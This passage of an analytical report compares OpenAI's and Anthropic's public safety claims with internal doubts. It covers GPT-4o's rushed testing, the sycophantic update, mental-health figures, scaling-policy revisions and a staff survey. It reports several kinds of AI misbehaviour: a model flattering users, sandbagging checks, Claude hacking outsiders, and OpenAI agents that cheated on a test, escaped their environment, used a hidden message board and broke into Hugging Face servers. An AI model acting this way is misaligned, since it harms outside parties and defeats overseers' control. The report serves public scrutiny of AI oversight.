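| Anonymous reporting to the board, regulators and an independent body | In part. California requires an anonymous internal channel at large developers and protects reports to the state. It doesn't require an independent body. | OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous hotlines. |
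| A culture of open criticism | No. | OpenAI endorsed "rigorous debate" in general terms. |
| No retaliation for going public as a last resort | Not in California's act. EU law protects it for some breaches. | Neither OpenAI nor Google accepted it in reply to the letter. |

The least progress has been on the third principle. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

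The letter is weak evidence of a gap under the four conditions because it doesn't pair a doubt with a particular safety claim. Kokotajlo's 2023 warning to Altman comes closer, since it reached the person who spoke for the company. But he described it publicly only in 2024, and it was about OpenAI's priorities, not whether a specific statement was true. The best-documented contradiction, between Altman's apology and his signature, concerns employment terms. The contracts are more useful for judging the rest of the evidence, because they made a former OpenAI employee's silence before May 2024 a poor sign of agreement with the company's safety claims.

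## OpenAI's claims about testing and mental-health safeguards

In May 2024 OpenAI added GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, to ChatGPT. That year three people who knew how the company had tested the model talked to The Washington Post. They spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. Their complaint was about the test schedule, so it is easier to compare with the company's statements than a general warning would be.

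### One week of tests for GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI and more than a dozen other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including safety testing. That October Altman announced a "preparedness" team to test models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. He wrote that OpenAI aimed to "set a new high-water mark for quantitative, evidence-based work". GPT-4o was the first big chance to use the team's procedure.

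According to the Post's story, which the Sun Journal reprinted, testers squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the tests took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. His team had rehearsed beforehand and had lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch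 an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

The fallback plan largely answers the complaint about the party, because OpenAI would have had something to launch whatever the tests found. But the plan depended on people recognising a bad result quickly, and a week can be enough time to run the tests but too little to interpret the results. The preparedness team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them.

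The employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass. They doubted that OpenAI was taking its own procedure seriously, but did not doubt that the model was safe to release. The preparedness team member came close to agreeing with them, saying that this was "not the best way to do it" and that the team had decided not to do it again. Held promised more time in future. Her account was compatible with his but more favourable, and she was speaking officially for the company, which makes this a mild case of upward bias.

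The Post also quoted William Saunders, the former Superalignment researcher, who had described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work at OpenAI. He resigned in February 2024, so he can't have witnessed these tests as an employee, but his remark suggests that OpenAI had rushed other safety work too.

### How good scores outweighed the testers' doubts

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users. The company admitted a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

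OpenAI trains a model by scoring its responses on several signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and adjusting it to produce more responses that score highly. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

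A small change to training can make it favour flattery, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model. Suppose, as an invented example, that a candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. On the main signal alone, training favours the candid answer. If users' ratings count for 30% of the total, the candid answer scores 6.8 and the flattering one 6.9, so training begins to favour flattery.

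The updated model then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result | Why flattery could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | No launch test tracked flattery |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Presumably passed, since a failure could block the launch | Flattery can harm users who mean no harm |
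| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model | People may like being flattered |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off | They did not explicitly name flattery as the problem |

The user trial was a poor guard against flattery, though it looks like the most realistic of these checks. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so becoming more flattering could help the model do well in the trial.

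When OpenAI was deciding whether to launch the update, it had good scores from the automated tests and the user trial, but testers were uneasy about something they could neither measure nor clearly name. OpenAI says it considered holding the update back because of these "subjective flags" alone, but launched it because the trial users had responded well. It now calls this decision "the wrong call".

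The decision was easier to make than it looks in hindsight. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, estimated that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and pointed out that strange models are common and that it is hard to tell what is wrong with them. A company that delayed a release whenever a tester had misgivings would release very little. But the good scores were not really evidence against this misgiving, because a model can get better at mathematics while flattering users more. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' judgment (Willison, 2025).

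OpenAI could also have measured flattery. It had discussed the risk internally for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but neither had led to a launch test. Steven Adler, who had led product safety and dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should definitely have had such tests, though he wondered what they would have shown. He later estimated that checking for flattery would cost less than $10 in computing power.

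Nothing suggests that OpenAI altered any figures. Like the delivery counts of the aid programmes in Afghanistan, its scores could be accurate without measuring what mattered.

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future launches, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the numbers look good. It also promised to announce small updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so the testers had almost no public safety claim to disagree with. OpenAI published their doubts within days, but did not say how many testers had been uneasy or quote them at length.

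### Altman's claim that OpenAI had mitigated the problem

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. On 2 September it set out plans for the next 120 days, including sending some sensitive conversations to a more careful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

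On 14 October, 42 days into that period, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental-health problems and would allow verified adults to use ChatGPT for erotica. OpenAI had probably made an important repair before this seemingly premature announcement. In a post quoted by HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT's mental health safeguards*, the company said it had updated ChatGPT's main model earlier that month with help from more than 170 mental-health experts.

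OpenAI did not publish figures until 27 October, when *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave them as percentages of users. The numbers of people below are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, slightly fewer than the total in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Claimed cut in poor responses, in live use | Cut found by clinicians, on hard cases |
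|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% | 42% |

Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show several kinds of sign. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because people who are already in distress use it too.

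OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially, because rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose that 500 people in every million are in danger and that a detector finds 450 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it flags about 1,450 people in total, fewer than a third of whom are in danger. The true numbers could be well below the published ones, or above them if the detector misses many cases.

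The claimed cuts are harder to interpret than the user numbers. OpenAI counts a response as poor if it does not fully meet the company's own guidelines, and the live-use figures compare the new model with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. OpenAI did not publish how often that version had responded poorly in live use. Suppose each of the 1.2 million people showing suicidal signs received one crucial reply a week. A 65% cut would reduce the number of poor replies from 120,000 to 42,000 if 10% had been poor, but from 12,000 to 4,200 if only 1% had been.

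The clinicians' smaller reductions are consistent with the live-use figures, because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations. They also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about which responses were acceptable. On OpenAI's automated tests, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91% in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from 27% to 92% in those about psychosis, mania and similar problems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on such tests don't represent average use. That caution is fair, but someone in a crisis may be having exactly the kind of conversation the tests imitate.

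OpenAI's figures support Altman's claim if "mitigated" means "reduced". But he also used the claim to justify relaxing a restriction, which requires the remaining risk to be small enough. A percentage reduction from an unknown starting point can't show that it is.

### Adler's objection

In 2021, Adler's team found that a customer's role-playing game running on OpenAI's technology was producing sexual stories, some involving children. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models. Adler worried most about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, and the company had no good tools for managing that.

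In a New York Times essay, which DT Next published in edited form as *Moral hazard*, he asked OpenAI to prove that the danger had passed. He complained that it had published its mental-health figures "without comparison to rates from the past few months" (quoted by Deepfake Watch). He wanted regular reports, perhaps every quarter, and noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish data on other safety problems.

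OpenAI published a before-and-after comparison of its models' responses, but did not say whether the share of users in distress was rising or falling. Even that trend would be hard to interpret, because the mix of people using ChatGPT changes as it grows. The share of users showing signs of psychosis could fall because the model had stopped reinforcing delusions, or because millions of new users without such signs had joined.

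His broader point, that the public could not check the claim, is much stronger. OpenAI wrote the guidelines, built the detector, chose the baseline and recruited the clinicians. It also warned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones, because its methods would keep changing. Quarterly reports would therefore help only if OpenAI ran both the old and new methods whenever it changed them. An outside evaluator with access to a sample of conversations could do more, though this access would raise privacy problems.

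Adler's essay is informed criticism but not evidence of private doubt inside OpenAI. He had left by January 2025, when he called the race to build AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*), so he had no inside view of the October update. He also wrote that he believed OpenAI wanted its products to be safe.

### The states' lawsuits

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and also named Altman as a defendant. Later that month, a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating the company, which said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) noted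 that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, which won users' trust. They say it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Arizona's further allegation that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks. The states want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT.

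The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) lists the assurances that Florida considers false. One is a LinkedIn post about how ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default. Florida says that the free version did not check users' ages, and that parental controls worked only if a family chose to link its accounts. A court can check the post's claim against how ChatGPT worked. OpenAI might answer that "by default" referred to protections built into the model, which don't depend on a parent's settings.

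Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes, to show that OpenAI knew of the dangers. The quotation supports that claim, but it is poor evidence of concealment because OpenAI published the report, unless the complaint is that a parent who sees only the advertisements would miss the warning. That would be a form of selective reporting, since few customers would look in a technical report.

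Florida's claims about GPT-4o's launch are less reliable. It alleges that the model needed months of testing and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who asked for more time. The Post reported neither, and Florida's supporting quotation is the one about the launch party. Except for those about OpenAI's public statements, Florida makes its allegations "upon information and belief", meaning it does not claim to know them first-hand. The accusation became harsher as lawyers repeated it, as also happened with the GPT-4 Turbo dispute in the Musk trial.

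Florida also connects the rushed tests to Raine and others who later used GPT-4o. But the tests OpenAI compressed were for catastrophic risks, and another month of testing for biological weapons risks might not have revealed how ChatGPT talks to a suicidal teenager. OpenAI had also changed the model repeatedly since its launch. By Florida's dates, Raine died before the late April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering, though staff had been discussing the model's flattery for some time before the update.

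OpenAI answered the eight states by citing its "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. In August 2026 it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards. It said "no system can be perfect" and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In a separate Florida investigation into a university shooting, the company denied responsibility. It said ChatGPT had given only factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

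Altman has been blunter, recently telling Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted the remark as evidence of callousness when she announced the state's suit, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). But Altman was also publicly admitting that ChatGPT will sometimes do harm, which makes it harder to argue that he hides this belief, whatever the company's advertisements suggest.

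A state can generally win a consumer-protection case by showing that a claim was likely to mislead ordinary customers. It does not have to prove that anyone at the company privately disbelieved the claim, so a victory for the states would not by itself establish a gap between public claims and private doubts like the one in Afghanistan. Their demands for documents might produce evidence of one. The most useful documents would be the testers' notes on the April 2025 update and any internal messages about whether "mitigated" was the right word.

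GPT-4o's launch comes closest to meeting the four conditions. Employees complained about the tests at the time, and OpenAI publicly defended those tests knowing of the complaints, though the two sides mostly disagreed about how much haste was acceptable. In the flattery episode, a documented internal doubt reached the decision-makers, but there is almost no public claim to compare it with. Altman's October statement is a clear public claim, but no insider's doubt from that month has surfaced.

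## Anthropic's risk reports and scaling policy

Anthropic has published hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, whereas OpenAI made most of its disputed claims in a sentence or two. Readers can therefore compare Anthropic's reassuring summaries with the detailed findings. Anthropic's own staff run many of the tests and write up the results. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, acknowledged the weakness of this arrangement in September 2026, writing, "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Ball (2026) singled out this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

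### The promise to pause

Anthropic released the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. For example, if a new model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon and the filters weren't ready, Anthropic would have had to stop work even if a competitor was about to release something similar.

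In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy and listed four ways it had fallen short of the old version. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, so they could have understated its abilities. Anthropic had also replaced one set of tests without updating the policy, and had not designed another to establish the safety margin the policy called for. It judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and its account remains on the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026).

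Anthropic volunteered that it had been three days late, which few companies would do. But for three of the four lapses, its remedy included changing the policy. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that this would prevent rushed, lower-quality work. That is plausible, but the change also made the next deadline much easier to meet.

| Version | Main change | Anthropic's explanation |
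|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Separate thresholds for automating junior AI research and for dramatically speeding up AI progress, plus a new one for helping state weapons programmes | To clarify which capabilities would need stronger safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders, or by insiders working for a state | "A minor revision" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to meet the strictest safety standards if competitors don't | One company pausing alone could make the world less safe |
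| 3.1, April 2026 | The main AI research threshold means doubling the pace of AI progress, not doubling researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |

The May 2025 revision was a short edit that widened the standard's exclusions. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, it also excluded engineers with the skill to steal a model and hide the theft, whoever they worked for. Eight months earlier, William Saunders had warned the Senate about theft by engineers at OpenAI.

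The most important change came in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

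In return, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, a public list of safety goals, and some commitments that apply if its competitors make similar ones. The goals are "not hard commitments", though the company says it will openly grade its progress on them. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, but this is a much weaker assurance than a promise to pause.

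The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He granted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". As with OpenAI's promise of computing power, many readers had overlooked wording that let the company back out.

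Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, but in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he thanked the company for saying in advance that it would not keep them. OpenAI gave no such warning about its computing power. Anthropic's openness is evidence against it having hidden a change of mind, though it doesn't help anyone who supported the company because of the original promises.

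By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its scaling policy, its fifth version of the year. Anyone checking whether the company followed the policy therefore needs to know which version applied at the time.

### Headlines and details in the 2026 documents

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and published three documents that assess its dangers: a system card, a sabotage risk report on whether the model might act in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and a broader risk report covering Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models. In these documents and the scaling policy, the qualifications usually appear near the reassurances.

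| Question | Headline | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Might Opus 4.6 sabotage something important? | The risk is "very low but not negligible" | This leaves out threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role |
| Can Opus 4.6 replace a junior AI researcher? | It does not cross the threshold | Ruling this out is "becoming increasingly difficult" and needs judgements "more subjective than we would like" |
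| Will models that can automate top research teams be safe? | Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk | It "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about AI that advanced |

Anthropic's sabotage report describes the risk as "very low but not negligible", which is an honest hedge but gives no number. One reader might take it to mean one chance in a thousand and another one in a million. A careless reader could also think it covers every danger the model poses, including its use by terrorists, although the introduction clearly states the narrower scope.

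Summaries of alignment are similarly vague. Anthropic described the previous model, Opus 4.5, in its system card as "broadly well-aligned", with "low rates of undesirable behavior". Whether a low rate is reassuring depends on how often people use the model and how bad the behaviour is. If a model misbehaved once in every 100,000 tasks and did ten million tasks a day, it would misbehave a hundred times a day.

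One check on Opus 4.6 looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Sandbagging makes tests for dangerous abilities understate the danger. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, covering several versions of Opus 4.6, and asked an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade them. A researcher then read the grader's responses on the transcripts it had marked as suspicious. Anthropic called this check "lightweight", according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. That description is accurate, because the researcher could catch false alarms, but no person was due to review a clever case of sandbagging that Sonnet 4.5 had missed.

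Mowshowitz complained in an earlier part of his review that most of the system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers had only days with the model. He could see both problems because Anthropic describes its methods in detail.

Anthropic also logs small corrections. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 at first described a commitment to write sabotage reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. On 10 February the company changed this to "all future frontier models", to match its original promise. But in a notice dated the same day, it described the promise as covering models "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5. The word "clearly" would let Anthropic skip the report for a model that was only slightly better.

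### The survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's judgement that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher rested mainly on staff opinion. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer show how close it was to that threshold, so Anthropic surveyed 16 employees. The fullest public account is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR, an outside evaluator, saw the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations.

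The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (an "L4" at Anthropic) within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven people chose the most sceptical option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five did not.

Anthropic then messaged the five directly. It reported in the system card that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them eventually agreed that the chance was under 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic told METR privately that this person "was clearly answering something different".

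The risk report said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR called this inaccurate because one of the 16 had not said either way. It also noticed that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements. Employees had doubted that modest improvements would be enough, but without that word, readers would think they had doubted improvements in general. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and wrote an updated review on that assumption.

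These are small errors, but both made the result look better than it was, which is upward bias on a very small scale.

The survey could have revealed a serious problem. If ten of the 16 employees had insisted that Opus 4.6 could do a junior colleague's job, Anthropic could hardly have said the model was below the threshold. The employees also knew the work better than most outsiders, so their scepticism is some evidence that the model couldn't do that job.

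The survey could not show that the risk was very low. If all 16 respondents had privately put the chance of the model crossing the threshold at 40%, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported unanimous agreement. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

The follow-ups are harder to judge. Asking people whether they understood a question is sensible, and METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. If three of those five had misread the question, and so had three of the other eleven, the follow-ups would correct only the mistakes that made the model look capable. An employee may also find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a conversation than to tick it on a form.

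The form's wording was probably a problem too. It told employees that their answers were a main input into deciding whether the model needed the next level of safeguards, and the key question appeared in a table asking about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this might nudge people towards sceptical answers. Its own trials of AI tools with software developers also made it doubt that people can judge accurately how much AI affects their work, though they could either overestimate or underestimate the effect.

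Sixteen people is also a small group. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model was ready, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 19% of the time.

Finally, even a perfect survey about replacing junior staff would not have ruled out all of the danger. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully replacing anyone, for instance by writing all the code and running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

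To its credit, Anthropic didn't rely on the survey alone. Crossing the threshold would have required it to make a case that it had addressed the model's most pressing misalignment risks, and it published the sabotage report anyway because it found the threshold so hard to judge. Elsewhere in his review, Mowshowitz responded to the survey with "Yikes", but he still thought Anthropic was right to release the model with the safeguards it had, and that every other company's system was worse.

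### What METR's agreement was worth

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it did not think the risk report established this. Given only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that anyone had used Opus 4.6 to automate a dangerous field of research.

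Anthropic could not have had the second of those when it decided to release the model. METR began its official review on 6 March, when it received the private material, and finished on 27 April. Its verdict is good evidence that the release turned out to be safe in this respect, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had adequate grounds for confidence in February.

METR's independence was also limited, because the pilot arrangement let Anthropic veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything from the text. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

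Anthropic has since given outsiders more power. In late April 2026, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, approve the choice of external reviewers. In September, it granted outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). These evaluators might hear an employee's first answer to a survey as well as the final one.

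### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Critics objected that it would override state laws and make it too hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a translation of the company's published proposals and that parts of it could be improved. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino had missed the central complaint.

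So did Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. On 19 October he wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, and listed nine things it had done that worried him. Amodei replied at length on X two days later, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) set out both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

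| Calvin's points | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips; $500 billion in computing deals; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business that predated his September call to slow down |
| Dropping unilateral commitments in version 3.0; writing a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside the policy, with nothing binding on internal use of models | The company needed the flexibility |
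| A reassuring letter to Congress about hacking by Claude; the remark "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he took responsibility |

Amodei told Calvin that some of the examples "were mistakes by Anthropic" but disagreed with his overall argument. He answered with nine of his own decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. One was supporting California's SB 53, which he said Anthropic had wanted to be stronger. Others included strict filters against biological weapons, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and publishing long risk reports and system cards. He also cited a delay to Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. The company had them in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026)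 quotes him as writing, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

Giving up a lead is better evidence of sincerity than a statement of values, because it requires a sacrifice. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had made real sacrifices, though he thought other considerations had forced the decision in several cases. But such sacrifices are little evidence that a particular document is accurate. A company could delay a model for four months out of real concern and still summarise a staff survey too favourably. The sacrifices also don't resolve Calvin's worry about pace. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before.

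Calvin's point about the compliance framework deserves more attention than it got. If the framework is the document SB 53 obliges Anthropic to follow, the company could break a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking that part of the law. Flexibility is a fair reason to keep the legal document modest and the voluntary one ambitious, but readers need to know which promises the state can enforce.

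The clearest safety claim on Calvin's list is Anthropic's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later walked this back. A misconfiguration does not rule out misaligned goals, because a faulty setting can give a model the opportunity to attack someone while its training determines whether it does. The letter therefore gave lawmakers more reassurance than the facts supported. But Calvin criticised it from outside the company, so his criticism is not evidence that anyone at Anthropic disbelieved the letter when it was sent.

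### Candour and selective emphasis

Anthropic's documents contain both claims of safety progress and doubts about it. The company published the five inconvenient survey answers, its breaches of its own policy and its admission that a dangerous threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Rumsfeld's staff published nothing comparable in 2006. Officers in Kabul could report small problems but not doubts about the whole mission, whereas Anthropic has published its unease about how subjective its main method of judging this risk has become.

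The selective emphasis is mostly in the summaries. A busy legislator is likely to read that no employee thought the model had crossed the line, and unlikely to find out that five had to be asked twice. Publishing the detail also makes the conclusion seem somewhat more credible than it should, because readers may assume that a company so open about its problems has weighed them properly. METR made its own assessment and found that the conclusion was probably true but didn't follow from the evidence in the report.

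The survey nearly meets all four conditions for a gap. The public claim and the employees' first answers date from about the same time and concern the same threshold, and Anthropic knew of the answers when it made the claim. But it is unclear whether the five employees understood the question, and four of them changed their answers. More importantly, Anthropic itself disclosed the disagreement, so it was hardly a private doubt. Only the fifth employee's failure to answer stayed private until METR's review, and that person may not have doubted the claim at all. No evidence has surfaced that the people who made the now-abandoned promise to pause disbelieved it in 2023.

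## The Hugging Face intrusion, the outside audit and three dismissals

Four months after METR finished reviewing Anthropic's risk report, it published an audit of a serious incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) were taking a cybersecurity test and looking for ways to cheat on it. They left the test environment and entered servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

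OpenAI then had to publicly explain an event that its own staff only partly understood. It let outsiders check some of the explanation. About five weeks after the outsiders reported, OpenAI fired two employees who had worked on the investigation, along with a colleague.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

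| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after its agents cause an outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected system, and cybersecurity tests resume |
| 10–12 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
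| 20 July | OpenAI links the break-in to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the agents' collaboration at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside auditors publish separate reports |

By its own account, OpenAI was slow to notice the intrusion, but it announced its involvement a day after discovering it. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

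OpenAI's first announcement was incomplete, and the company later added that the agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI might have released the news in pieces to soften it, or because it was still finding out what had happened. The auditors' experience supports the second explanation, since they saw OpenAI's understanding of the incident change during the audit.

OpenAI's most revealing admission is that in late May, the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered, although another team had seen signs of it weeks earlier. They fixed the faults they knew about, which happened to wipe the board, but the agents soon rebuilt it after the leaders restarted the tests.

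As in Afghanistan, people close to the problem knew something that the people making decisions did not. But there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI made the news sound better when passing it to their superiors. The team may have written an accurate report that the right people never read, or may not have realised what it had seen. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how this happened. The most useful document would be whatever the team wrote in May, with a list of who received it.

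In its letter to Congress about hacking by Claude, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration. OpenAI was blunter about its own models in August, writing that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and listing four patterns of bad behaviour, including cheating on tests and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI had been investigating for five weeks by then, which made it easier to be definite.

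On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, revealed that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions during its tests. Both involved real accounts and services, according to a letter to OpenAI from the office of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman. Casar asked OpenAI to release logs from the July incidents. In a second letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called the company's 31 August reply "insufficient" because it had not released them.

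After the August reports, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents won't escape from test environments. OpenAI, which did not contradict this, called the incident a "warning shot" and said many other companies' models would soon have similar abilities.

### What the auditors could see

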